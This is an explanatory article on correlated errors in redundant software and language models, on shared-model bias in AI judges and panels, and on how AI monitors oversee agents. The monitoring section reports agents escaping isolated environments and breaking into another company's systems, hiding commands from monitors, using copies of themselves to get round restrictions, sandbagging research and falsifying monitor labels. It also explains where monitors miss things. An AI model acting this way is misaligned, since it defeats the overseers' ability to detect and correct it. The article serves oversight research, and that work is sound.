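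Eckhardt and Lee had no measurements of input difficulty, so they made up a distribution that they considered realistic. In it, about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and each of the others causes between 1% and 10% of programs to fail. For a majority vote to fail less than once in a billion inputs, a developer would need five versions if failures were independent, but 17 under this distribution.

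Adding versions can even make voting less reliable, because when more than half of all programs would fail on an input, a larger group is more likely to have a failing majority. The coding agents in Ron and colleagues' experiment came fairly close to that threshold. About 38% of their programs failed on the 419 inputs that most of the faulty programs got wrong, and those inputs account for nearly all the failures that remained after voting.

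### Different methods, different difficulties

A developer can also make the teams work differently, for example by requiring different programming languages or test methods. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to this case. Each input now has one difficulty for programs written by method A and another for programs written by method B:

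joint failure rate = E[θA · θB] = E[θA] · E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. It is negative if those inputs tend to be easy for the other, and the versions then fail together less often than independence predicts. If both teams use the same method, the covariance equals the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's formula.

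To continue the example, suppose each method has a difficulty of 0.1 on 1% of inputs and 0.001 on the rest, but the hard inputs may differ from one method to the other.

| Share of method A's hard inputs that are also hard for method B | Joint failures per million inputs | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 101 | 25 times as many |
| 50% | 52 | 13 times as many |
| 10% | 13 | 3 times as many |
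| 1% | 4 | the same |
| 0% | 3 | a quarter fewer |

The covariance becomes negative only when the overlap falls below 1%, the level chance alone would produce. But a developer can get most of the benefit of a different method without reaching independence. Cutting the overlap from 100% to 10% removes 88 of the 101 joint failures, while going from 1% to zero removes only one more.

Using two methods also guarantees that a mixed pair fails together no more often than the average of an all-A pair and an all-B pair. This is because (θA − θB)² is never negative, so the average of θA · θB cannot exceed the midpoint between the averages of θA² and θB². A mixed pair can still fail together more often than an all-A pair if method B is much less reliable. The guarantee does not hold for majority voting among three versions, and Littlewood and colleagues note that a mixture of methods can then do worse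 than a single one.

There is little evidence of negative covariance in practice. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in Knight and Leveson's data and a negative one in data from an experiment with planted errors. Littlewood and colleagues called the negative case "rather contrived", and in 2001 they saw no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real system.

### Same mistakes and different mistakes

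The theory does not explain why an input is difficult. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson looked for reasons by locating the faults that made the 27 student programs fail (*Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, 1990).

In some cases, different student programmers made equivalent logical errors, such as forgetting to check for an angle of 180 degrees. Brilliant and colleagues took this as a sign that some parts of the problem were harder than others. The students seem to have agreed, since they gave "surprisingly similar" answers when Knight and Leveson asked which parts had caused the most difficulty.

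In other cases, the errors appeared to be unrelated, but the programs still tended to fail on the same inputs. Brilliant and colleagues concluded that some special cases cause trouble in several parts of a solution. As an invented example, suppose three radar points lie almost on a straight line. One program may fail because its formula for a circle divides by a number close to zero, and another because rounding distorts its measurement of an angle.

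A developer who searched two programs for the same mistake would therefore underestimate how often they fail together. Brilliant and colleagues also thought that minor differences in how the teams worked would do little to reduce correlated failures. The experiment with coding agents supports this view, since changing the programming language barely reduced identical failures.

By contrast, Knight and Leveson's two examples of faults that did not produce correlated failures are ordinary slips. One program used the wrong index to look up a coordinate and failed 1,297 times. Another failed 607 times because its programmer forgot to set a function's return value in one branch. People can make slips like these anywhere in a program, so there is less reason to expect them to make different programs fail on the same inputs.

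### Where shared difficulty comes from

An input can be hard because a familiar method gives the wrong answer for it, as in the coding agents' circle mistake. The smallest circle that contains the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) has a radius of 5, but the circle that passes through all three has a radius of 13. A program that calculates the larger circle will wrongly report that the points do not fit inside a circle of radius 6. The two circles are the same whenever all three angles of the triangle are below 90 degrees, so a program with this mistake can pass many tests. Ron and colleagues found the mistake in programs from several agent systems and in all three languages.

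Independently built systems can also fail on the same cases because their specification is ambiguous. The specification for the launch program did not make clear which way round to measure the angle between two lines, which could be 179 degrees or 181, for example. The choice makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but the programs had to compare numbers with a function that ignores small differences, so the two measurements gave different results in borderline cases. Ron and colleagues traced failures in programs by Gemini 3.1 Pro to this ambiguity. The programs counted as wrong because the reference program measured the angle the other way, so the difficulty of an input can depend on which interpretation is treated as correct. The ambiguity remained even though Knight and Leveson had carefully corrected the specification and believed that it had caused none of the shared faults in their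 experiment.

Two systems may also fail together because they receive exactly the same data. Knight's *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (1987) describes a test that he and Paul Ammann ran on the student programs. When a program failed, they moved each radar point by at most 0.1 on a map about 80 units wide and ran the same program again. According to Littlewood and colleagues, the chance of a second failure ranged from zero to 99%, depending on the fault. Some faults affected only a tiny region of possible inputs, so a small shift could avoid them.

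Littlewood and colleagues also cite records from Tandem, whose computers ran two copies of the same software on loosely connected machines. The machines were rarely in the same state, and the arrangement survived 82% of software failures. Identical copies can therefore be a useful backup if their circumstances differ enough, which they did not on Ariane 501. But small changes to the data cannot supply a missing fact. When the Tornado gave no IFF reply, any system that relied on the reply lacked the same information.

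Shared training and tools can lead to the same errors in separately built systems. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, note that separate teams often have a similar education and use the same reference books. In the launch-program experiments, every student and every coding agent received the same function for comparing numbers, so an error in that function could have affected all the programs. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) notes that AI developers train on overlapping public data and build new models from the same earlier ones, so it treats coming from different companies as weak evidence that two models are independent.

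Failures are most strongly correlated when both systems use the same model. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), two agents running on one model failed on 39.4% and 37.2% of their missions. They failed together on 36.3%, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures were independent, which gives a correlation (ρ) of about 0.92. In some arrangements one agent handed its work to the other and could have passed on its errors, but the pattern also appeared when the agents worked separately. Agents on models from different companies failed together less consistently. Even in the least dependent arrangement, the odds that one agent would fail were about 18 times higher when the other had failed. Some missions were probably hard for every model, but that alone would not explain why sharing a model made the dependence stronger.

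### Where the theory may not fit AI models

Both versions of the theory assume that only the difficulty of each input connects the two programs. Salako and Strigini call this the independent sampling assumption and doubt that real projects often satisfy it. It fails when something affects the two chosen programs in particular. A common background does not necessarily violate it. If every programmer who might do the work learned from the same textbook, the effect of the textbook's errors is already part of θ.

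AI models that learn from the same data may badly violate the assumption of independent development. In the example, hard inputs had a difficulty (θ) of 0.1. Suppose this is because one in ten collections of training data contains a wrong formula, and every model trained on such a collection fails on all the hard inputs. On average, two models trained on separately chosen collections will both fail on 1% of the hard inputs, while two trained on the same collection will both fail on 10%. Eckhardt and Lee's formula predicts 101 joint failures per million inputs for both pairs, since θ is 0.1 either way, but the pair with shared training would average about 1,000.

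The formula then needs a third term:

joint failure rate = (E[θ])² + Var(θ) + E[c]

Here c(x) is the covariance between the two models' failures on input x. It is zero if the developer picks the models independently, and positive if shared training makes them more likely to fail together on that input.

The same problem arises if one model learns from another's output, because the second model may pick up an error that few other models make. An input that triggers this error has a low θ and so looks easy, but both of these models may fail on it. Comparing a large number of models would not reveal this risk, so a developer would have to test the particular pair.

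Contact between teams can also reduce joint failures. Salako and Strigini point out that sending a correction to every team removes a likely cause of faults from several versions, although it may spread one mistaken view of the problem. Boeing decided against separately written software for its 777 airliner because keeping the teams apart would have limited the communication between software and system engineers that helps catch errors in the requirements. Salako and Strigini add that deliberate links between projects can make versions fail together less often than complete isolation. For example, a developer who knew which inputs the first version handled poorly could have the second team concentrate on them.

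The theory also assumes that inputs arrive at random with fixed frequencies. Someone trying to get past two AI systems would look for the hard inputs instead. In the original example, both versions fail on 1% of the hard inputs, about 100 times their joint failure rate in ordinary use.

The theory fits a checker that reads another system's answer less well than it fits two systems that solve the same problem separately, because the answer becomes part of the checker's input. A plausible wrong answer may mislead a checker that would have solved the problem correctly by itself. A checker may also detect an obvious error in the answer even if it would have made the same error itself.

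In one respect, the theory is easier to apply to AI than to human programmers. Littlewood and colleagues thought it would rarely be possible to measure θ, because that would require many independently written programs for the same task. Coding agents can now produce dozens of programs cheaply, although someone still has to know the correct outputs. Repeated attempts by one model measure θ only for that model. The results also depend on the test inputs. Nogueira and colleagues found that programs from the same model failed in more similar ways on edge cases than on ordinary inputs. A test without edge cases would therefore make two copies of a model look more independent than they are.

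## How often do different language models make the same mistake?

Hundreds of language models have answered the same published test questions, so researchers can compare their mistakes without commissioning any programs. They first have to work out how often two unrelated models would agree by chance.

### Why plain agreement misleads

Suppose two models each answer 90% of questions correctly, and their errors are independent. Both will be right on 81% of the questions, so they will agree at least that often. If each were right half the time, both would be right on 25%. The more accurate pair agrees far more often, even though errors are independent in both pairs.

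Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, avoid the problem by looking only at questions that both models get wrong, and counting how often the two choose the same wrong option. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use all the questions but subtract the agreement that the models' accuracy would produce by itself. They start from *error consistency*, a measure that other researchers devised to compare image-recognition programs with people:

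error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Here two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. Models with accuracies a₁ and a₂ would agree on a fraction a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) of the questions if their errors were independent. Error consistency is 0 at that level of agreement and 1 if the models always agree. For two equally accurate models, it equals the error correlation ρ.

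Goel and colleagues saw two weaknesses in this measure. It counts two different wrong answers as agreement, and it ignores how confident the models are. If one model gives an option a probability of 51% and another gives it 49%, they may choose different answers even though they are almost identical.

Their own measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), keeps the formula but calculates both kinds of agreement differently. For observed agreement, they multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each option, add up the products for each question, and average over all the questions. The result is how often the models would choose the same option if each picked at random according to its own probabilities. For expected agreement, they use:

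expected agreement = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) × average of 1/(k − 1)

Here p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and k is the number of options. The last factor assumes that independent models spread their errors evenly over the wrong options.

Suppose two fully confident models each get 80% of four-option questions right. Both are right on 70% of the questions and both are wrong on 10%. They give the same wrong answer on half of that 10%, so they agree on 75% of the questions overall. Independent models would agree on about 65.3%, so CAPA is about 0.28. Error consistency would be 0.375, because it also counts as agreement the 5% of questions on which the models gave different wrong answers. CAPA therefore better reflects the risk of false agreement.

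### The same wrong answer

Kim and colleagues compared models' wrong answers on two public leaderboards, which rank models by test score. On Stanford University's HELM leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options. The figure there was 42%, compared with about 13% for random choices.

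Some pairs of models gave the same wrong answer much more often than average. When a Google model and one from the company Writer both missed a HELM question, they gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two. A developer who picked one to check the other because they came from different companies would have gained almost nothing.

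The comparison with random choices assumes that all wrong options are equally tempting, but test writers often try to include one that looks right. Suppose 75% of wrong answers to a question go to one tempting option, and the other two wrong options split the rest evenly. When two models that choose independently are both wrong, they would then give the same answer 59% of the time, almost exactly the HELM average. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike. The 60% figure is good evidence that false agreement is common on such tests, but weaker evidence that the models have learned the same mistakes from a common source.

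*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports even more agreement. Models that missed a legal question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, which the paper links to how attractive some wrong options were. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

Models also make similar mistakes when there are no answer options, so tempting options can't be the whole explanation. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models made rough numerical estimates and tended to miss on the same questions and in the same direction. The correlation between two models' average errors on each question was 0.83, or about 0.65 by methods that limit the influence of extreme values.

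On the Hugging Face leaderboard, two models gave the same wrong answer about 7 percentage points more often if they shared a developer, and about 8 points more often if they shared a base architecture. On HELM, a shared developer added only 2 points, but accuracy mattered more. Kim and colleagues' estimates imply that two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average would give the same wrong answer more often than two average models, by about 13 points on HELM and about 5 on Hugging Face.

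### Better models, more similar mistakes

Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. This held on two sets of hard questions, and in all 14 subjects of the larger set, MMLU-Pro. The researchers worry that as models improve and people find it harder to spot their mistakes, developers will rely more on AI checkers that are becoming less independent.

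Goel and colleagues looked briefly for causes. The trend was steeper among models that developers had trained further to follow instructions, perhaps because many developers use similar examples for this. Two models, Falcon and Llama, had a CAPA of 0.04 before this training and 0.17 after it. Goel and colleagues also compared a Falcon model of the usual transformer design with one of a different design, called Mamba. The instruction-trained versions of these two had a CAPA of 0.11, so they were less alike than the Falcon and Llama transformers. The comparison covers very few models, but it suggests that training may matter more than design.

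Wrong answer keys could create a false trend of this kind. Suppose 2% of a test's answer keys are wrong, and two good models are always marked wrong on those questions. The table shows how correlated the two models' errors would appear if their real errors were independent.

| Real error rate of each model | Apparent ρ caused by wrong keys |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.02 |
| 5% | 0.28 |
| 1% | 0.66 |

As models improve, mistakes in the answer key account for a larger share of their recorded errors, so the models seem to fail together more often. This probably doesn't explain much of Goel and colleagues' result, because their models still missed many questions. Two of the better-known ones scored 41% and 51% on MMLU-Pro. Mistakes in the key are a more serious problem for anyone who tests the newest models on old, easy questions.

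*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* checks how much wrong answer keys could affect its results. An audit flagged 5.5% of the questions as possibly having wrong keys, but removing them changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%.

### Are some questions simply hard?

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) make a more fundamental objection in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. Like Eckhardt and Lee, they argue that varying difficulty can by itself make failures coincide. They used the same leaderboard data as Kim and colleagues, who included Garg. They fitted a statistical model that gives each question a difficulty and each language model an ability, then measured how far the agreement between language models exceeded the statistical model's predictions. By this measure, most of the correlations were much smaller, and some went from strongly positive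 to slightly negative.

But Jo and colleagues warn against concluding that the models are independent. They had to estimate each question's difficulty from the models' own answers, so a question can look hard just because similar models share a mistake. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, they found almost no excess correlation. As they added models from other companies, some of which could answer questions that OpenAI's models missed, the correlation among OpenAI's models reappeared.

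One proof shows that a sufficiently flexible account of question difficulty can explain any pattern of agreement between models. Researchers must therefore agree on how independent models would behave before they can use the data to tell how much of the overlap comes from hard questions and how much from shared training.

In a simpler check, Goel and colleagues had sorted the questions by how many models answered them correctly. CAPA was nearly the same at every level of difficulty, with a slight rise for the hardest questions. This makes it less likely that difficulty caused the trend towards more similar mistakes, but it doesn't answer Jo and colleagues' broader objection.

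The reason two models make the same mistake matters to a developer mainly when choosing a remedy. A third model with different training might catch a false claim that the first two learned from the same source, but adding another model won't help with a question that is hard for every available model.

### Effects on judging, training and hiring

To test how shared mistakes affect marking, Kim and colleagues used the answers of each developer's most accurate model as the key for marking other models. Each of these judges overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted a wrong answer whenever it had made the same mistake. Several especially inflated the scores of models from their own developer. The judges also underrated models more accurate than themselves, because they marked correct answers wrong on questions they had missed.

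A judge model usually reads another model's answer and decides whether it is right. Goel and colleagues studied this with nine judges, 39 other models and 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro. Each model answered every question twice, once by choosing an option and once in its own words. They calculated accuracy and CAPA from the multiple-choice answers, and the judges marked the written answers without an answer key.

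All nine judges gave higher marks to models more like themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between marks and similarity, as measured by CAPA. Some of the higher marks are deserved, because accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65 and remained statistically significant for every judge. It was 0.60 or more for the five smallest judges and 0.45 or less for the four largest.

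Qwen2.5-72B, acting as a judge, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers to questions without answer options as correct, and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. The judge ranked the two models in the wrong order and probably accepted many wrong answers from both, since questions are rarely easier without options.

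These results don't prove that similarity makes a judge lenient. Goel and colleagues note that to test this properly, researchers would have to make a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable, and nobody yet knows how to do that.

Dissimilar models also had an advantage in a training experiment. In *weak-to-strong* training, a small model trained on a task labels examples, which are then used to train a larger model. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, the larger models were right 75.1% of the time before this training and 82.5% after, although the small models were right only 79.2% of the time. The larger model generally improved more on tasks where its mistakes were less like the small model's. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in the two models' accuracy.

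Goel and colleagues think the larger model gains knowledge that only its teacher had. To test this, they trained the same larger models on correct labels and looked at the questions these versions got wrong. On those questions, the models trained on the small teacher's labels were right 42% of the time when the teacher was right and about 12% of the time when the teacher was also wrong. The larger models also avoided many of their teachers' errors. When the teacher was wrong but the version trained on correct labels was right, the version trained on the teacher's labels was right 72% of the time.

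Similar mistakes can affect people when many organisations rely on AI for the same kind of decision. Kim and colleagues had 20 models score résumés against job descriptions, then simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% received none, though some of them may have been unsuitable.

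Correlation was not always harmful. In a second simulation, each firm could hire only one person. Successful applicants did best when every firm used the same model, because the applicants it favoured received several offers and could choose between them. The firms hired the strongest applicants most often when they used each developer's latest model. These models made more similar choices than randomly selected models did, but they were more accurate.

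### Three forecasters and 568 questions

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of a yes on 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. Spiro calculated each error by subtracting the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no) from the model's probability, so a forecast of 70% for something that didn't happen has an error of 0.7. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.77.

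Because the events were in the past, the models might have learned some outcomes in training. Spiro removed 154 questions on which all three models were right and more than 95% confident. The mean correlation on the remaining 414 was 0.78. This filter misses questions whose outcome only one or two models had learned, but those questions would probably make the models' errors less alike.

Spiro contrasts the 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, citing a 2014 paper on the wisdom of crowds. That contrast may be misleading, because Spiro's measure includes the outcome in both forecasters' errors. Suppose two forecasters average 70% for events that happen and 30% for equally common events that don't, and that their forecasts otherwise vary independently with a standard deviation of 20 points. Their errors would correlate at 0.69 just because neither knows what will happen.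 A fair comparison would need individual people's forecasts on the same 568 questions.

The 0.77 is still a good reason not to expect much from averaging the three models, but it is weaker evidence that they share false beliefs. The combined forecast of Metaculus users had a mean squared error of 0.084, much lower than the 0.161 for Claude, the best of the three models. However, the users could revise their forecasts as news arrived, while the models saw only the question and some background.

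### How many votes is a panel worth?

Statisticians have a simple way to express how much correlation weakens a group. If n independent scores each have variance v, their average has variance v/n. If every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of the average is larger, as *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) sets out:

variance of the average = (v/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

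The *effective number of votes* is the number of independent scores whose average would have the same variance:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For right-or-wrong answers, ρ is the same quantity as in Gorbett and colleagues' joint-failure formula. Spiro's three models have a ρ of 0.77, so their effective number is 3/2.54, or about 1.2. Spiro gives 1.3, which is what the formula would give for an unlimited number of models. *Odds Law* (2026) points out that the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, so a thousand models with a ρ of 0.1 are equivalent to no more than ten independent ones.

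*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven model families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted a model as wrong if it disagreed with their most common answer. The average ρ was 0.39, which gives an effective number of 2.18.

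The "two votes" are therefore another way of expressing the average correlation, and Kohli did not derive them from the panel's accuracy. But that accuracy was also disappointing, as the majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% in Kohli's simulation of independent judges. On three other tests, the best judge beat the majority by 2.5 to 6.5 points, although a developer would need the correct answers to know which judge was best.

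All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 pairs of sentences, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them, or 9%. Kohli estimates that if the judges' errors were independent, about 0.02% of unanimous answers would be wrong. On another 22 pairs, all nine judges were wrong but did not all give the same answer.

Kohli estimates that people would do better, with an effective number between 4.0 and 5.8. The estimate uses samples of ten labels from each item's 100 and treats the people as interchangeable, which would hide any tendency for particular people to make the same mistakes. The people's labels also determined the correct answer. Both problems make the comparison with people much less reliable than the figure for the nine judges.

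A panel with a low effective number can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports that 21 combinations of models and instructions, used to check labels for online shopping, were worth only about 2.6 votes, but the panel outperformed each of its members. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges built on models that anyone can download were worth 3.5 votes.

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) also notes that the formula directly matches the variance of the panel's average error only if the members' errors vary by the same amount. For right-or-wrong answers, equal error rates meet this condition. The formula ignores how accurate the members are, so nine independent judges who were usually wrong would still count as nine votes.

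Most of the models that Kim, Goel and Spiro tested date from 2024 or earlier. Chen (2026) tested newer ones in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, including Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.1 in one group of 15. The table compares the studies. The effective numbers for Spiro and Chen, and all the upper limits, are calculated from the published correlations.

| Study | Models | Average ρ | Effective number | Upper limit (1/ρ) |
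|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiro, forecasts | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Kohli, pairs of sentences | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| *SynthAVE*, product labels | 21 combinations | 0.36 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, judging | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| Chen, mixture of easier tests | 15 | 0.46 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Chen, MMLU-Pro | 15 | 0.38 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Chen, competitive programming | 18 | 0.27 | 3.2 | 3.7 |

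The tests differ too much to show a trend over time, but the newer models' correlations are in much the same range as Kohli's. Among Chen's 15 models, whether two models came from the same provider made little difference to their correlation. On MMLU-Pro, the average ρ was 0.40 for models from the same provider and 0.38 for models from different ones.

### When every model is wrong

Majority voting, like any other method that picks one of the models' answers, fails on questions that every model gets wrong. Chen calls the share of such questions β (beta). The accuracy of any of these methods is therefore at most 1 − β. Chen also proves that, with three or more models, the correlations between pairs of models do not determine β.

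Two hypothetical groups of models show why. In both groups, each model is wrong on 25% of questions and every pair of models has a ρ of 0.12.

- In group A, each model has a 10% chance of error on half of the questions and a 40% chance on the other half.
- In group B, all the models are wrong on about 4% of the questions, and each has a 22% chance of error on the rest.

In group A, a model is more likely to be right than wrong on every question, so a majority vote will almost always be right if enough models take part. In group B, the vote will be wrong on at least 4% of questions no matter how many models take part. The effective number of votes is the same in both groups, so a developer cannot use it to tell which situation applies.

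Chen measured β directly for 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 missed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, while a standard calculation from their pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. The best single model was right on 83.6%, and picking the right model for each problem could have raised accuracy to 94.8% at most. In competitive programming, 18 models all failed on the same 5 of 63 problems. These counts are small, and the problems that all 67 models missed are the first places to suspect a wrong answer key. Correcting a few such errors would lower β noticeably.

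Actual votes fell well short of the ceiling. Chen tried every group of three from the 15 models. On average, the majority vote was less accurate than the group's best member, by 10 points on MMLU-Pro and 2 points on the easier tests. Weaker models often outvoted a stronger one. Among models of similar accuracy, however, lower correlation seemed to help. Three different models with an average ρ of 0.42 scored an average of 2.7 points higher than three attempts by the best single model, whose errors had a ρ of 0.80.

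Multiple-choice tests can hide joint failure. For each of 130 multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science, at least one of 52 models answered correctly. Chen then removed the options from 79 of these questions and had models answer in their own words. On 10 of the 79, or about 13%, every model was wrong. When dozens of models choose from a list of options, at least one is likely to pick the right answer by luck.

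Multiple-choice tests can therefore exaggerate false agreement, because there are only a few wrong answers to choose from, and understate how often every model lacks the right answer. Chen's figure for free answers relies on marking by a panel of five language models, which may have shared some mistakes. The figure also includes joint failures in which the wrong answers differed, as well as false agreement.

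## How well do AI models monitor other AI models at work?

The models in those studies answered test questions separately, and researchers checked their answers against a key. At work, a monitor usually reads what another model has already written or done. It has no answer key, and somebody has to act on its verdict. According to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), AI monitors are now the main oversight of the agents that AI companies use internally, and developers often build these monitors from their own models.

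### From transcript to alarm

A monitor works from the record of a session, which may include the agent's finished output, its actions (such as commands, file changes and emails) and its *chain of thought*, the step-by-step reasoning that many models write before they act. Some monitors also read the agent's internal activity, the numbers its network computes as it works.

An action alone can show wrongdoing, as when an agent deletes a database it had no permission to touch. But a security hole in a program may look like an honest mistake unless the agent's chain of thought shows that it was deliberate. For this reason, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026), in *Loss of Oversight*, a report from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), call the chain of thought the most informative signal currently available. They regard monitoring actions alone as a minimum, useful when a harmful action is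 obviously incriminating.

The monitor then scores the session, for example from 0 to 10 or by level of severity. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lists mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies among the things a monitor may look for. Long sessions need an extra step, such as hierarchical summarisation, a method described in Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*. A model summarises individual interactions and then summarises the summaries. This greatly reduces the amount of reading, but if the first summary omits the incriminating detail, anyone who reads only the later summaries will miss it.

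Finally, a score above a threshold triggers an automatic safeguard or human review. A monitor that runs before an action, such as Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code, can stop it, while one that runs after the session can only report what happened.

The right threshold depends on how many flags people have time to read. Suppose agents complete 500,000 sessions a week, 50 of which involve serious misbehaviour, and staff can read 100 of the flagged sessions, picked at random.

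| Threshold | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Sessions flagged | Real cases that staff find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1% | 4% | about 5,050 | about 1 |
| Medium | 0.1% | 20% | about 540 | about 7 |
| High | 0.01% | 50% | about 75 | 25 |

With the low threshold, the monitor flags 48 of the 50 real cases, but staff read only about one of them. Staff find the most real cases with the monitor that has the worst miss rate, because they can read everything it flags. They could do better with a lower threshold if they read the highest-scoring cases first and the real cases were near the top.

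### What developers have disclosed

In 2026, OpenAI described how it monitored its internal coding agents. The main monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI's most powerful model at the time, which received everything the agent had seen and done, including its chain of thought. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* reports that the monitoring covered around 99.9% of internal coding traffic and that sessions were reviewed about 30 minutes afterward.

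According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the system monitored tens of millions of coding sessions in its first five months. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for cases such as coherent scheming, where a model deliberately pursues hidden aims. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many of them from staff provoking misbehaviour on purpose.

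That is fewer than one alert for every 10,000 sessions. The rate could be this low because the agents seldom misbehave or because the monitor misses most of what they do wrong. OpenAI says the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, as well as others. This is encouraging, but behaviour that an employee noticed is probably easier to detect than behaviour nobody noticed. The best AI reviewer in Yang and colleagues' test likewise did better on bugs that people had caught than on those they had missed. The share of deliberately planted misbehaviour that OpenAI's monitor missed would be a better guide to its reliability.

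Anthropic reported that an early version of its Claude Code classifier missed nine of 52 dangerous actions, or 17%. Because the sample is small, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

Anthropic uses several layers of monitoring for its own internal agents, and people read roughly thirty summaries a week, according to Help Net Security. AI models therefore do nearly all the reading. Anything the automated layers miss is unlikely to appear in those thirty summaries, so the human readers mainly catch false alarms.

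Monitoring also has to be switched on. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were running a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's conclusion that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in if it had been running. OpenAI reached this conclusion after it knew what the agents had done, so it is weaker evidence than an alert at the time would have been. But the incident shows why a coverage figure should specify which work it covers. The 99.9% refers to internal coding, and a company can monitor nearly all of its coding while leaving other work unmonitored.

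Gaps in coverage limit even a very good monitor. If a monitor catches 90% of incidents in the work it covers, but covers only 80% of the work, it catches 72% of incidents overall. The share is lower if the uncovered work is riskier, which is likely when developers try new models and tools before connecting them to the monitor.

All of these figures come from the companies themselves. monika_j and Hobbhahn propose that independent evaluators work inside a developer and test its claims, including that its monitors cover every internal use, would detect an agent operating outside the company's control, and can be trusted. Apollo Research, where Hobbhahn works, has announced a first pilot with OpenAI. There is some reason to test whether the monitors can be trusted, because one of Anthropic's case studies from July 2026 describes models falsifying labels for AI monitoring.

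### Why use a model as a monitor at all?

People cannot read this much. At five minutes each, ten million sessions would take nearly 1,000 full-time readers five months, and OpenAI's total was higher. The realistic alternative to an AI monitor is usually a person who checks a tiny sample, or no monitoring at all.

Even when people do the monitoring, they are not especially good at it. In Anthropic's trial, the paid testers let through most of the dangerous commands that the classifier blocked. A model does not tire during a shift and can apply the same instructions to every session.

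An imperfect monitor can also catch a recurring problem. If it detects only one in five instances of a bad habit, and its misses are independent, it has about a 99% chance of flagging at least one instance when an agent repeats the habit 20 times. That may be enough for the developer to find and correct the cause. But if the monitor doesn't recognise the habit as bad, it may miss all 20. Many problems are recognisable, though. OpenAI's monitoring found agents that encoded commands to hide them from monitors, called other copies of themselves to get round restrictions, and tried to upload files to the public internet.

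In October 2025, Anthropic reported an attempt to train models to reason about malicious tasks without detection. A monitor that read both the chain of thought and the output prevented this in the models of the time. In March 2025, however, Anthropic had found that models could deliberately underperform in machine-learning experiments without being caught by simple monitors. Such sabotage is harder to spot than an unauthorised upload because it is easily mistaken for poor research.

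A developer's strongest model has the best chance of understanding what the agents are doing, but using it as the monitor makes it more likely that the agent and monitor are the same model. OpenAI deals with this partly by running several monitors on each session, including older models. An older model may have different weaknesses, but it may also fail to follow more advanced work.

### Does a model go easy on its own work?

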